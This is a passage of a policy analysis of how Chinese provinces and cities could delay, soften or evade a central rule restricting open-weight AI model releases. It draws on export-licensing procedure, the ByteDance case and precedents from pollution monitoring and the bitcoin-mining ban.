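The 2001 regulations give the decision to the Ministry of Commerce, but the 2009 measures hand most of the work to the provinces. A company applies to its province's commerce department, which considers the effect on trade, while the province's science department considers the technology. The commerce department then grants or refuses permission. DeepSeek and Alibaba would apply to Zhejiang's commerce department, Moonshot and Z.ai to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau, and MiniMax and StepFun to Shanghai's commerce commission.

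| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Application, before serious negotiations with the foreign side | The company | None |
| Review of the effect on trade | Provincial commerce department | 30 working days for both reviews |
| Review of the technology | Provincial science department | Within the same 30 days |
| Letter of intent, which allows the company to negotiate | Provincial commerce department | Valid for up to three years |
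| Signing of the contract | The company and its foreign partner | None |
| Export licence, after a check of the contract | Provincial commerce department | 15 working days |

The reviewers have to weigh national security and economic benefits. Under the 2009 measures, the science department considers whether an export would endanger national security and whether it fits China's policies on science and industry. The commerce department considers whether it fits trade policy and helps exports and the economy. A provincial official who wanted to approve a release could therefore find grounds for it in the measures. Ministry officials would apply the same criteria, but without a lab in their own city to consider.

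The procedure is designed for a company that negotiates with a particular foreign partner. Users download a model without negotiating, and the only contract is a standard licence that they accept by using the file. An automatic export licence could avoid most of the resulting difficulties. If the ministries withdrew it without changing the procedure, a lab and its provincial commerce department would have to work out what counted as the contract, who the foreign partner was and when the export began.

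If both reviews took as long as the measures allow, the lab would wait 45 working days, or about nine weeks. By comparison, Moonshot published its latest weights within two weeks of the launch. In nine weeks a competitor could easily release a better model, so a slow review could discourage open releases even if the province never refused one.

A licence requirement is also harder to enforce on weights than on machinery. The ministry's spokesperson said exporters of solar technology will need a licence to deal with banks, tax offices and customs. Any of these can stop an exporter who doesn't have one. A lab that gives away a file receives no payment from abroad and sends nothing through a port, so it can publish without an official ever asking for a licence.

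### ByteDance's application in 2020

The best-known application under this procedure concerned TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the app's American business. On 28 August the Chinese ministries revised the export catalogue for the first time since 2008, adding technology that TikTok depends on, which recommends content to users based on their data. The next day Xinhua published an interview with a Chinese trade professor, Cui Fan, who said ByteDance should study the new list and consider whether to suspend its talks with buyers.

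A commerce ministry official said at the time that companies had to apply to their provincial commerce department before negotiating seriously over a restricted technology. ByteDance is based in Beijing, so it applied to the city's commerce bureau, and it announced the application on 17 September. A week later, ministry spokesperson Gao Feng confirmed that the bureau had received the application and was handling it according to the law.

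The bureau never announced a decision. Its 30 working days to decide would have run out in early November 2020. By then American courts had begun to block Trump's separate order banning the app. President Biden revoked that ban in June 2021 but kept the order to sell.

ByteDance's case confirms that the provincial step was applied in practice, but it is much weaker evidence that a municipal bureau could decide such a matter alone. The city of Beijing's bureau may have handled the paperwork, but it is very unlikely to have made the decision. The central government had changed the catalogue during the negotiations, and a national news agency had told the company how to read the change. When China and the United States reached an outline agreement on TikTok in September 2025, a deputy head of the national cyberspace administration said that the Chinese government would review the technology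 export.

The case also does not show whether a local government would resist the central government, because their interests aligned. The city had little reason to help an American buyer take over a Beijing company's most successful foreign product. Their interests could conflict over open weights. Most applications also differ from ByteDance's, because a provincial department dealing with an obscure company and a minor technology probably gets no calls from the leadership. A release by a famous lab would be closer to the TikTok case.

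### Will the provinces keep this role?

The ministries have not said whether provincial departments will handle the new AI entries. The lawyers who spoke to Yuyuan Tantian said companies were now mostly waiting for clearer operating instructions.

Some signs suggest that the ministry wants more control. In 2020 its department for trade in services explained the changes to the catalogue, but Announcement No. 48 came from its Bureau of Security and Control, which also collected the comments. That bureau handles controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the ministry itself decides on licences for them. The temporary registration also bypasses the provinces.

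But the ministry may have centralised registration only because a central system was quick to set up. The ministry already had the platform, and the temporary duty took effect on the day it was published, which left no time to train 31 provincial departments. If the ministry expects to license nearly every open release automatically, it also has little reason to fight the provinces over who issues the licences.

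Whether the ministry or the province decides on licences would matter far more under a strict rule. Zhejiang could only lobby on DeepSeek's behalf if the ministry kept the decision. If the ministry left the 2009 measures in place, Zhejiang itself would license DeepSeek, a company in which it has an indirect stake.

### The filing for AI services

Labs also deal with provincial offices when they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Seven central bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, effective that August. According to a draft prospectus submitted to the Hong Kong stock exchange in March 2026, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm.

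The measures contain little detail about the procedure, which officials developed in practice. A lab first applies to its province's cyberspace office, submitting a security assessment, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office checks the documents, tests the model and often asks for corrections. It then passes the application to the CAC, which makes the final decision. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

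Provinces make the final decision only in simpler cases. If a company builds an app on a model that has already been through the national procedure, it can register the app with the provincial office alone. Local offices completed 105 such registrations in 2024.

The tests mainly cover what the model tells Chinese users. Under technical requirements from 2024, a provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering risks such as subversion, discrimination and the violation of privacy. It must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. A model could pass all of these tests and still be dangerous if a foreign hacker used it.

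The 2023 measures do not require a lab to file just for publishing weights, for example on Hugging Face. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. All six labs in this report run services in China, so they file for their chatbots anyway.

The filing still affects open models indirectly. Under the 2024 requirements, a provider that builds its service on another company's model has to use one that has been filed. If the CAC refused to accept a new DeepSeek model, DeepSeek could still legally publish the weights, but Chinese companies could not easily use them in public services. Foreign users would be unaffected, so the filing would not keep dangerous weights out of foreign hands.

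A separate rule on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, is even less useful for this purpose. According to the same prospectus, providers have up to ten working days after a service starts to file its details. By then, thousands of people could have copied a model published the day the service started.

### Turning the draft into an order to withhold

The central government could use the export rules in several ways to stop open releases, and each would give the provinces a different amount of power.

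The mildest change would be to drop the automatic licence for open-sourcing. Under the 2009 measures, labs would then need an individual decision from their provincial commerce department for each model that met the thresholds. Three departments would interpret the same text for labs in Hangzhou, Beijing and Shanghai, unless the ministry reserved decisions on the AI entries for itself.

A stricter order would move the most capable models from the restricted list to the prohibited one, and no office could then license them. There could still be doubt about whether a particular model met the definition, which companies decide for themselves under the current registration rules. A province might support a lab that claimed its model fell outside the definition because it ranked eleventh in the world, but the province would have no formal power to decide.

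Both changes would normally involve a draft and months of comments, during which labs could publish whatever they had ready. For urgent cases, the Foreign Trade Law has long allowed the commerce ministry, with the State Council's approval, to temporarily restrict or ban exports of a specific technology outside the catalogue. The ministry could send such an order to all six labs on the same day, and it would carry the State Council's authority as well as the ministry's.

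All of these are export measures, so on paper a lab could still publish its weights for users in China. In practice this would be difficult, because anyone abroad can download from an open website, wherever its server is. The lab would have to check every user's identity and forbid users to pass the file on, and the model would then no longer be open in the sense used here. An effective ban on exporting weights would therefore come close to a ban on publishing them. Hangzhou's start-ups would want a domestic exception, but it could not allow free public downloads.

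## How a province or city could weaken the rule

A local government could protect its lab without openly defying the centre. It could ask for a softer rule while the ministries were still writing it, or apply the finished rule loosely or slowly. It could also help a lab that had been caught breaking the rule, or take in one that another city had treated strictly. Under the October 2026 draft, local leniency would make little difference because, according to Xinhua, the ministries promise automatic licences for open-sourcing. It would matter if the centre withdrew that promise or banned some releases outright.

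### Lobbying while the ministries write the rule

Provinces can lobby without legal power because they have plenty of access. MOFCOM invited comments on the October draft's list of technologies, technical thresholds, controls and easier treatment of some exports, and asked organisations to stamp their comments with an official seal. A city's commerce bureau could have submitted comments just as a company could, though a governor would more likely raise the matter in person.

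Local leaders make such visits for other reasons too. Ma (2017), in *Guardians and Gridlocks*, a dissertation on how Chinese localities compete for high-speed railways, quotes a local newspaper on the new Party secretary of Shaoyang, a city in Hunan province. Within about a month of taking the post, the secretary went to Beijing and visited nine central bodies in less than four days, including the Party's Organization Department, the commerce and finance ministries and the national railway company.

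Ma argues that China's rulers divide such decisions among agencies that can each block them. A ruler can easily force one agency to give way once, but forcing several to do so repeatedly is hard. Localities with bargaining power and good tactics can therefore win better terms. By the same argument, they should have less success where a single agency controls a policy.

The export catalogue falls somewhere in between. Two ministries issue it, and they assessed the October draft with the departments in charge of each industry, according to the official answers that Wallstreetcn reprinted. But a city lobbying for open weights would be asking the centre to accept a security risk, a harder request to grant than a railway. Cities lobbying for railways were competing for shares of a growing budget, as central investment in railways rose from 51.6 billion yuan in 2004 to 709.1 billion in 2010.

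A seemingly technical change to the rule could be a valuable concession. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gave the threshold as 2 trillion parameters in its opening summary. If the ministries raised it to 3 trillion, the size test would no longer cover Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion, although the ranking test still might. A city could also ask the ministries to delay applying the rule for a few months to models that its lab had already announced.

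A city that failed the first time could try again, because the ministries promise to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, and AI models become outdated quickly.

Outsiders would see lobbying mainly in the differences between drafts, which are hard to interpret. The only documented lobbying on the October draft is by companies, which influenced it, according to two lawyers who took part in the discussions. But Yuyuan Tantian also reports that some of the AI criteria kept changing to follow the industry's latest developments, so the ministries might have changed a threshold because a lab complained or because models had grown.

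### Reading the thresholds generously

Officials can interpret a threshold loosely only if their job includes applying it. For now, companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Provincial offices would apply the thresholds only if the ministry let them license AI models.

Provinces and cities would have little freedom in applying the size test. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, so outsiders would soon notice if a local office had passed a 2.1-trillion-parameter model as a smaller one. The number of training operations is harder to check, because a lab may not disclose how much text it trained the model on.

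The ranking test gives officials more discretion, because public evaluations can rank the same model differently. Suppose a model with 1.9 trillion parameters ranks eighth on one evaluation and thirteenth on another. A sympathetic official could rely on the second, or wait until a competitor's release lowered the model's rank on the first.

The ministries have tried to limit this freedom by setting specific technical indicators for most of the new technologies. Vague rules do not always help the labs. The founder of a start-up that sells AI to foreign businesses told Cailian Press that smaller firms used to have to guess what the rules allowed, and that many were cautious abroad to be safe.

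No province has yet had the chance to stretch the new AI thresholds, because they are still part of a draft.

### Approving releases without much scrutiny

Provinces already have the power to review exports of restricted technology under measures from 2009. China Justice Observer's database entry, *Measures for the Administration of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, lists these measures as still valid. But under the State Council's regulations on technology trade, provinces manage technology exports only on the authority of the central trade ministry. If the ministry distrusted Zhejiang's reviews, it could try to take back the power to review exports.

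An office could rush through a model's approval well within the time that the 2009 measures allow, perhaps because it lacked expertise rather than because it favoured the lab. Yuyuan Tantian rightly argues that testing a model for dangers costs far less than training one, so research institutes and government departments can do it too. But a department would still need many chips to run the largest models, and staff who knew what to look for. A provincial science department that had neither might accept the lab's own test results.

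Outsiders would find it hard to tell favouritism from inexperience in a province's decisions. Comparing provinces would help, for example if Shanghai approved every model within days while Beijing refused similar ones. The ministry could notice such a difference more easily than foreign researchers could. Under Guangdong's guide to restricted technology, companies apply for import licences through the ministry's own online platform and send paper copies to the province. Exporters already register on that platform, so the ministry could probably see the provinces' export files too.

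As with the thresholds, there can be no case involving the new AI entries until they take effect.

### Delay

Slow review would hurt a lab that needed a licence, since its weights would stay offline until a decision. Provinces can stall without refusing, because the 2009 measures let them ask an applicant to correct or complete the paperwork. The closest AI case is ByteDance's 2020 application, on which Beijing's municipal commerce bureau never announced a decision, but that silence suited the central government.

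A city that wanted to help its lab would be slow to pass on a ban. If the central government sent a notice to Zhejiang, and Zhejiang, Hangzhou and Gongshu District each took four working days to study it, DeepSeek would receive it more than two weeks after it was sent. By then DeepSeek could have published the weights of a model that was already online.

Local governments could delay the rule only if the notice had to pass through them. The October announcement applied directly to exporters from the day the ministries published it, so no local office could hold it up. If the central government instead sent a notice through local governments, a delay might show up as a cluster of model releases between the dates of the central and local notices. It is unclear whether a local government has delayed an AI rule this way, and an instruction to a handful of companies might never become public.

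### Protecting a lab from penalties

A city has little formal power to spare a lab from punishment for an illegal export. The commerce ministry can impose fines under the technology trade regulations, and serious cases can lead to criminal charges. Shanghai's planned leniency towards open-source projects covers only minor violations, and publishing a banned model is unlikely to count as one. A city could, however, offset a fine by giving the lab a grant or computing vouchers of equal value.

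Help of this kind would be easiest to spot at Z.ai and MiniMax, which are listed in Hong Kong and have to publish accounts. An unusually large government grant soon after a fine would raise questions. Hong Kong regulators, whom mainland cities do not control, can also punish listed companies that mislead investors. DeepSeek is private, so outsiders might never learn that a city had compensated it.

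The published accounts of the October rules do not describe a penalty against any lab, so they do not show whether a city would intervene if a lab were penalized.

### Offering a lab a new home

Many Chinese cities already offer AI companies offices and subsidies, but none can exempt them from a national ban. Moving to another province would help a lab avoid the ban only if provinces applied it differently.

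Each company applies for export approval in its own province, so a lab with a subsidiary in a more lenient province could try to export through that subsidiary without moving its engineers. DeepSeek, for example, has companies in both Hangzhou and Beijing. The ministry could prevent this by requiring the company that developed the model to apply, and it would have good reason to if several labs suddenly changed provinces. Outsiders could look for such changes in company records and in the name on the model's licence.

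It is unclear whether any lab has changed cities to escape a strict regulator. In the best-known departure, Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and the American company Meta later agreed to buy it. In April 2026 China's state planning commission demanded that the companies undo the deal, Caixin reported. That case concerned a foreign takeover rather than open weights, but it suggests that moving from Beijing to Shenzhen would do little for a lab under a central ban, since even moving abroad did not put Manus beyond the central government's reach.

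### When would an official look away?

Most of these methods require an official to take a personal risk for a local benefit. A simple model, made up for this report, can illustrate when the risk would be worthwhile. Its numbers are not estimates.

Suppose a local official gains B if a lab breaks the rule and loses C if blamed for it, and p is the chance that the centre both notices the breach and blames that official. The official tolerates the breach if B is greater than p × C. If B is 1 and C is 10, the official tolerates it whenever p is below 0.1.

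| Breach | p | Expected cost (p × C) | Does the official tolerate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factory secretly releases waste at night | 0.05 | 0.5 | Yes |
| A lab openly publishes a banned model | 0.95 | 9.5 | No |
| A lab publishes a model that the official had approved as just below a threshold | 0.08 | 0.8 | Yes |

An open release is public, so p is close to 1 if the official was supposed to stop it. At p = 1, the official would tolerate the breach only if the benefit were more than ten times the value used in the model. Pollution is harder to trace, because a factory can hide it and inspectors who find dirty water in a river may not know where it came from. Pollution fell where China installed automatic monitors, which suggests that officials do respond to a greater chance of being caught.

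In the last row, the weights are just as public, so the centre notices the release just as easily, but it has more difficulty blaming the official. The official can say that the model ranked thirteenth on a respected evaluation, or that the lab supplied the wrong figures. If the centre is certain to notice but has only an 8% chance of blaming the official, p is 0.08. An order that requires judgement therefore protects officials more than a plain ban does.

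The centre can respond by raising C, the official's penalty for being blamed. If C were 100 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 0.01, and the official would no longer approve the doubtful model. But the higher penalty might also make officials refuse harmless releases, which would hurt an industry that the centre wants to promote.

The model leaves out the official's loyalty to the Party and any friendship with the lab's founder. It also assumes the official knows about the release in time to stop it.

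### One release may be enough

Even if nearly all officials enforced the order, a single failure could defeat its purpose. Once one lab publishes a powerful model, anyone can copy it, and the other labs' restraint can't undo the release. A pollution rule, by contrast, still makes the air cleaner if one factory in twenty ignores it.

Suppose that eight labs each had a 5% chance of publishing a banned model in a given year, whatever the others did. The chance that all eight complied would be 0.95^8, or about 66%, so the chance of at least one release would be about 34%. To keep that chance below 5%, the central government would have to reduce each lab's chance to about 0.6%.

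Local interests would account for only part of the risk that model weights are released despite the rule. An employee could also leak them, or a hacker could steal them. If eight labs each had an independent 4% chance of a release without local leniency and 5% with it, that leniency would raise the chance of at least one release from about 28% to 34%.

The labs' chances of publishing may not be independent. All eight would face the same order, and the rest could use any loophole that one lab's lawyers found. If a crisis distracted the centre, enforcement might weaken in every city at once. A lab might also publish for fear of losing developers to a rival that had already done so. But if the centre severely punished the first lab to publish, the others would probably become more careful.

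Shared causes can make a first release less likely but a wave of releases more likely. Suppose enforcement is weak in one year out of ten, and each lab has a 41% chance of publishing in a weak year and a 1% chance in any other year. Each lab's average chance would still be 5%, but the chance of at least one release in a given year would fall to about 17%. In a weak year, though, about three labs would be expected to publish. If the labs' chances were perfectly linked, all eight would publish or none would, and the chance of any release would be 5%.

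How much one release matters depends on the purpose of the order. If the centre wanted to keep a dangerous ability, such as writing advanced malware, out of foreign hands, one release could defeat the order. If it wanted Chinese labs to earn more from their online services, an occasional release would do limited harm. A weak model from a minor lab would also matter less, because it would give foreign users little they did not already have.

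### Drafting or enforcement

Local interests are more likely to weaken an order while the ministries are drafting it than after it takes effect. A governor who asks for a higher threshold breaks no rule and would probably do no worse than irritate a ministry, even if the centre knows who asked. Letting a lab ignore a finished ban is much riskier for the governor, and the release would be public.

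An exemption written into the draft rule would have a larger effect than lax enforcement. Lax enforcement makes a lab more likely to publish a banned model, but an exemption lets every lab publish the models it covers, and most labs that wanted to would probably do so. The central government might accept the exemption because it considered those models harmless, in which case the exemption would not be a failure of control.

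Local governments can weaken the rule during drafting only if drafting takes long enough for them to be heard. The ordinary procedure gives them that time. The October draft was open for comment for a month, and the ministries took several months longer than that to finish earlier revisions. A temporary ban sent directly to the labs would leave local governments almost no time, and a governor would take a greater risk by asking for an exception to an urgent security order. Local influence would then depend on enforcement, above all on whether the ministry still let provincial offices decide which models the order covered.

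## How the centre enforces orders that cost provinces money

Chinese provinces have had to carry out central orders that cost them far more than a ban on publishing model weights would. In 2021 they closed most of the world's largest bitcoin-mining industry within about two months. But in the previous decade, many cities under-reported their air pollution, and officials in Shaanxi province stalled on written instructions from Xi himself. Compliance depended largely on what the centre could check itself and how much it cared.

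### Replacing, grading and punishing officials

The centre can replace local leaders at short notice. On 13 February 2020, three weeks into Wuhan's lockdown, it replaced the Party secretaries of both Hubei province and Wuhan, the provincial capital. The new provincial secretary had been mayor of Shanghai, and the new city secretary had run Jinan, in Shandong province. Leaders from elsewhere have few ties to local companies, which makes them useful for enforcing orders those companies dislike.

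The Party exercises routine control through annual evaluations. Each level of government grades the leaders one level down, and the grades affect their pay and promotion (Teets 2024, *Paralysis versus Obedience*). The centre can add an urgent policy to these evaluations as a "key task". Some targets also carry a veto, so a leader who misses one gets no credit for the others. The centre would need to change the targets of only Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang to cover the main open-weight labs.

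Evaluations work less well when superiors cannot observe the results. In 2022 Teets surveyed 1,500 local officials from 28 provinces and found that they spent an average of 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing reports about their work. Teets argues that many officials now find it safer to document a procedure than to solve a problem. A provincial office could therefore document a model's safety review at length while barely testing the model.

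Officials in the survey also said what they would do with a central policy that they knew would harm their community. About 38% would carry it out in full, though some of them may have exaggerated their obedience. Another 46% would try to adjust it to avoid the harm, and 16% would try not to implement it fully. Public discontent made officials more reluctant than slower growth or lost revenue did. An order to withhold weights would annoy founders and programmers, but it would be unlikely to cause street protests in Hangzhou.

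Officials who disobey may face the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI), the Party's anti-corruption body, which can detain them for months without access to a lawyer. The Party also punishes inaction. Teets cites a count of 119,224 officials sanctioned in 2020, of whom 50,527 had shirked their duties. An official who was slow to pass on a notice about model weights could also be punished.

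### Inspection teams and ministry offices

The centre also sends inspection teams to the provinces. The teams stay for weeks, take complaints from the public and report to the centre rather than to the governor. In 2016 and 2017 environmental inspectors visited all 31 provinces, which then disciplined about 18,000 officials.

The centre had to send a team to Shaanxi to deal with illegal villas that developers had built in the protected Qinling mountains. Xi first ordered officials to deal with the villas in 2014. Local officials counted 202 and reported that they had solved the problem. Xi sent five more instructions over the next four years. In July 2018 the centre sent the team, led by a deputy head of the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI), and the authorities eventually found 1,194 illegal villas and demolished nearly all of them. State television broadcast a documentary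 about the case in January 2019.

The Qinling case is the best evidence that local officials can stall even on an order from Xi. They could stall because they controlled the count of illegal villas, and few people in Beijing would have gone into the mountains to check it. Model releases are easier to verify because an official in Beijing can check Hugging Face in a minute.

If the centre distrusts a local office, it can also put the office under a ministry's command. In 1998 the central bank replaced its provincial branches with nine regional ones, partly to stop provincial leaders from pressing branches to approve loans. It went back to provincial branches in 2023, when the centre had other ways to control local lending. The Ministry of Commerce could take AI licensing away from the provinces without building a new network, because it already has its own offices in Hangzhou and Shanghai,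 which issue licences for some traded goods.

### Limits on local investment funds

The centre has also tried to restrict how localities invest in companies. In January 2025 the State Council issued 25 measures on government investment funds, partly to stop localities from all backing the same industries (Xinhua, *China to promote high-quality development of government investment funds*, 2025). Localities could no longer create a fund solely to attract outside companies (KrASIA, *How will China's government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?*), and counties needed approval from a higher level of government to start a fund (China Daily).

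The measures were partly meant to stop local governments from using these funds to poach companies and skilled staff from their neighbours, according to the introduction to CSET's translation, *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025). Several cities had courted AI firms in much this way.

The centre tightened its rules on government investment funds again in 2026. On 12 January the planning commission issued trial rules for evaluating where the funds invest, according to Xinhua's *China issues government investment fund evaluation rules* (2026). Caixin Global's *China overhauls state investment rules in push for tech efficiency* (2026) described the rules as an attempt to discipline a sector full of redundant projects. In June the State Council told counties and urban districts that, in principle, they should not set up new government funds, according to Wang Jinghua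 (王景华, 2026) of the credit-rating agency Dagong.

These limits have not yet stopped cities from investing in the labs. Hangzhou, Shanghai and two other cities bought stakes in Z.ai in the six months after the January 2025 measures. Doing so did not necessarily breach the measures, which restrict the creation of funds more than individual investments. Under the 2026 trial rules, funds are also to favour industries that the national catalogue encourages, including AI.

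The rules could still reduce local stakes over time. Hangzhou's Shangcheng District, one of Z.ai's investors, would now find it hard to start a government fund for the next such lab. If districts invest in fewer labs, fewer local managers would have reason to complain about an order to withhold weights. But the rules would not help the centre stop a release.

### Xi's complaint about AI projects

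At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, Xi criticised local governments for choosing the same few industries, naming AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025). The People's Daily put the remark on its front page, although state media usually print Xi's more formal statements. Bartley notes that Xi also denounced officials who chased ambitious projects to win promotion and avoided responsibility when the projects failed.

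Ministries took up the theme. On 29 August Zhang Kailin, an official at the planning commission, promised to avoid "disorderly competition" in AI and said that each province should build on its own strengths (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 the Party journal Qiushi published the text of Xi's speech at the conference, in which he told cities to develop their own strengths and avoid "homogeneous competition" (Qiushi, 2026).

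The new five-year plan, released in March 2026, calls for coordinated construction of computing infrastructure. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads this as the centre reasserting its authority over where data centres go. Local governments had raced to build them without enough regard for electricity supply or demand.

The provinces remained interested in AI. In December 2025, provinces and large cities again named AI and humanoid robots among their priorities for 2026, according to CGTN (2025). The five-year plans of the 31 provinces mention AI more than 1,400 times, according to People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026). Of these provinces, 23 plan to improve their computing infrastructure and 17 plan to work on models and algorithms. In the same article, Zhang was still warning against disorderly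 competition, almost a year after first doing so.

Xi had asked a question and set no limit, so the provinces' AI plans do not show that they ignored him. The State Council had also published its plan to spread AI through the economy in the same week as Zhang's first warning. A governor who heard both messages could reasonably announce an AI plan with a local speciality, and many did. Anhui, which makes electric cars, plans a foundation model for vehicles, and Ningxia plans datasets on its wine industry.

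The episode suggests that a general warning about open weights would change little while the centre was also promoting AI. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a direct order. None of the criticism concerned open models. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, notes in DigiChina's forum that the government promised to support open models in its March 2026 work report.

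### Cleaner water, where the centre was measuring it

Pollution rules offer a better test because they cost local companies money and researchers can measure whether officials enforced them. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) uses the fact that a river monitoring station can detect pollution from a factory just upstream but not from one just downstream. If local officials cared only about the readings, they would be strict with the upstream factory and lenient with the downstream one.

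The study covered 161 stations on major rivers from 2000 to 2007, using production data on 17,726 firms and separate emissions data on 9,797. The government had sited the stations mainly for hydrological reasons, before the readings mattered to anyone's career, so factories on either side should have been similar at first, and He and colleagues checked that they were. They then estimated how productivity changed with distance on each side of a station and measured the jump at the station itself.

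Polluting firms just upstream were over 24% less productive than those just downstream, meaning they produced less from the same labour, equipment and materials. They also discharged over 57% less organic pollution, as measured by chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure for water. Local officials had pushed the upstream firms to buy treatment equipment and change how they worked, which cost money without adding to output. Firms in cleaner industries showed no such gap.

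The gap appeared only after 2003, when the centre began tying water readings to promotion. It came mostly from cities whose leaders could still be promoted. It also faded within a few kilometres upstream, since pollution from farther away hardly affected the readings. So officials were willing to impose heavy costs on local firms, but mainly on those whose pollution the centre could measure.

China's average water reading improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007. The true improvement was probably smaller, because officials had concentrated on the water just upstream of the government's monitoring stations. If the centre restricted the release of model weights, officials might similarly concentrate on public download sites and neglect weights that labs passed privately to business partners.

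### What happened when cities lost control of the readings

Officials can also falsify measurements. Before 2013, city environmental bureaus collected air pollution readings and sent them to the centre, which did not validate them. The centre then connected the stations to a national system that transmitted their readings in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from just before and just after each city joined the system.

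Greenstone and colleagues had data from 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, a class of small airborne particles, rose by 35% immediately after monitoring was automated and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no jump, so the air itself had not suddenly become dirtier. The instruments for PM10 had not changed either. In their 2020 working paper, the researchers also estimated the effect city by city and found significant under-reporting in 33 of 74 cities. Poorer cities and more polluted ones tended to under-report more.

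Officials in some cities then found other ways to influence the results, such as spraying water near the sensors or, in Xi'an, stuffing cotton or gauze into the equipment. In 2016 the centre took the stations away from city governments and hired six private companies to run them. Each company covered cities in several provinces, and the environment ministry paid for the work so that no city would pay its own monitor.

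Many cities began giving their monitors other business. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) examines contracts between cities and the six companies. After the reform, the probability that a city had given a contract to its own monitor rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted.

After such contracts, reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. Fisman and colleagues estimate that the collusion cancelled 65% to 130% of the improvement from the reform in those cities. Cities also punished fewer polluters near the stations.

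Any order on model weights that relies on outside testing could be undermined in the same way. If the centre asked testing laboratories to certify that a model lacked dangerous abilities, a city could reward a lenient laboratory with unrelated contracts. Some of the obvious testers already have local ties. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, evaluates advanced models for dangerous abilities and was set up with the city's support. A rule based on parameter counts would be much harder to corrupt.

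### The ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add transactions to a shared ledger, and the winners receive new coins. Electricity is their main running cost, so China's energy-rich provinces attracted them. In the rainy season, Sichuan's dams produced more power than the grid could carry, and miners bought some of the surplus. Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia sold them cheap coal power. Local power companies gained customers willing to set up in remote valleys, and local governments gained investment and some tax.

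The centre tried to discourage cryptocurrency mining before banning it. In January 2018 a central working group on financial risks told provinces to guide miners towards an "orderly exit", but few left. In April 2019 the planning commission put mining on a draft list of industries to eliminate, but the final list that autumn omitted it. It is unclear who persuaded the commission to remove it, though the mining provinces had an obvious motive.

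In September 2019 China had about 76% of the world's bitcoin-mining power, according to the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance. China's share fell to 46% by April 2021, as mining grew faster elsewhere.

On 21 May 2021 a State Council committee under Vice-Premier Liu He called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading. Inner Mongolia had already announced a ban after missing its energy targets. Xinjiang and Qinghai issued closure orders in June. Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mining sites by 20 June, just as the rainy season was bringing the surplus power that had attracted the miners. In September the planning commission and ten other central bodies banned new mining projects nationwide and ordered existing ones to close.

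The Cambridge researchers estimated China's share of bitcoin mining at zero in July and August 2021. They located miners from the internet addresses of computers connected to several large mining pools, and miners could disguise those addresses. But the computing power of the whole bitcoin network, which anyone can estimate from public data, also fell by about half between May and early July, so the closures were real and very fast.

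The shutdown of Bitcoin mining was incomplete. Cambridge estimated that China still had 22% of the world's mining power in September 2021 and 21% in January 2022. The researchers suspected that many miners had never stopped and had hidden their locations during the summer. Some used power from outside the main grid or spread their machines across many small sites. The network's total computing power had recovered by January, so Chinese miners may have been running a little over half as much as before the ban.

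Bitcoin mining in China later grew again. Reuters reported in November 2025, four years after the ban, that China's share had reached about 14% of a much larger network, with miners using cheap power and spare data-centre capacity in places such as Xinjiang. Some local offices were evidently not checking closely for mining.

The contrast between 2018 and 2021 is the most useful part of the case for understanding control over open-weight releases. The provinces had much the same interests in both years, but they did little when a working group asked for an orderly exit in 2018 and acted within weeks when a vice-premier's committee demanded a crackdown in 2021. The priority the centre gave the issue explains the difference better than local stakes do.

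### The punishment of Xiao Yi

The official most closely associated with the ban is Xiao Yi, a former Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province. From 2017 Xiao gave subsidies and a reliable electricity supply to a company that ran more than 160,000 mining machines there and used about a tenth of the city's power. He had officials falsify statistics and reclassify the company's electricity use to conceal its mining.

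In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. The case was heard there because the centre usually has senior officials tried outside the province where they worked, which makes it harder for former colleagues to interfere.

Xiao was punished only partly for supporting bitcoin mining, although many reports presented that as the reason for his sentence. He had also taken about 125 million yuan in bribes over more than a decade, most of them unrelated to mining. The CCDI announced its investigation in early May 2021, about two weeks before Liu He's committee called for the crackdown, so Xiao could hardly have been defying the nationwide ban.

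The case still raised the risk for other officials, because the court treated support for an industry the centre disliked as an abuse of power. Support that seemed acceptable in 2017 became evidence against Xiao in 2023. The centre now encourages open releases, but an official in Hangzhou who rewards them might worry about a similar change of policy.

### Alibaba, Ant and Hangzhou

The campaign against internet platforms hit two Hangzhou companies, Alibaba and its financial affiliate, Ant Group. In the autumn of 2020, Ant was about to raise more than $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share offering in history. Many Ant employees lived in Hangzhou and held shares.

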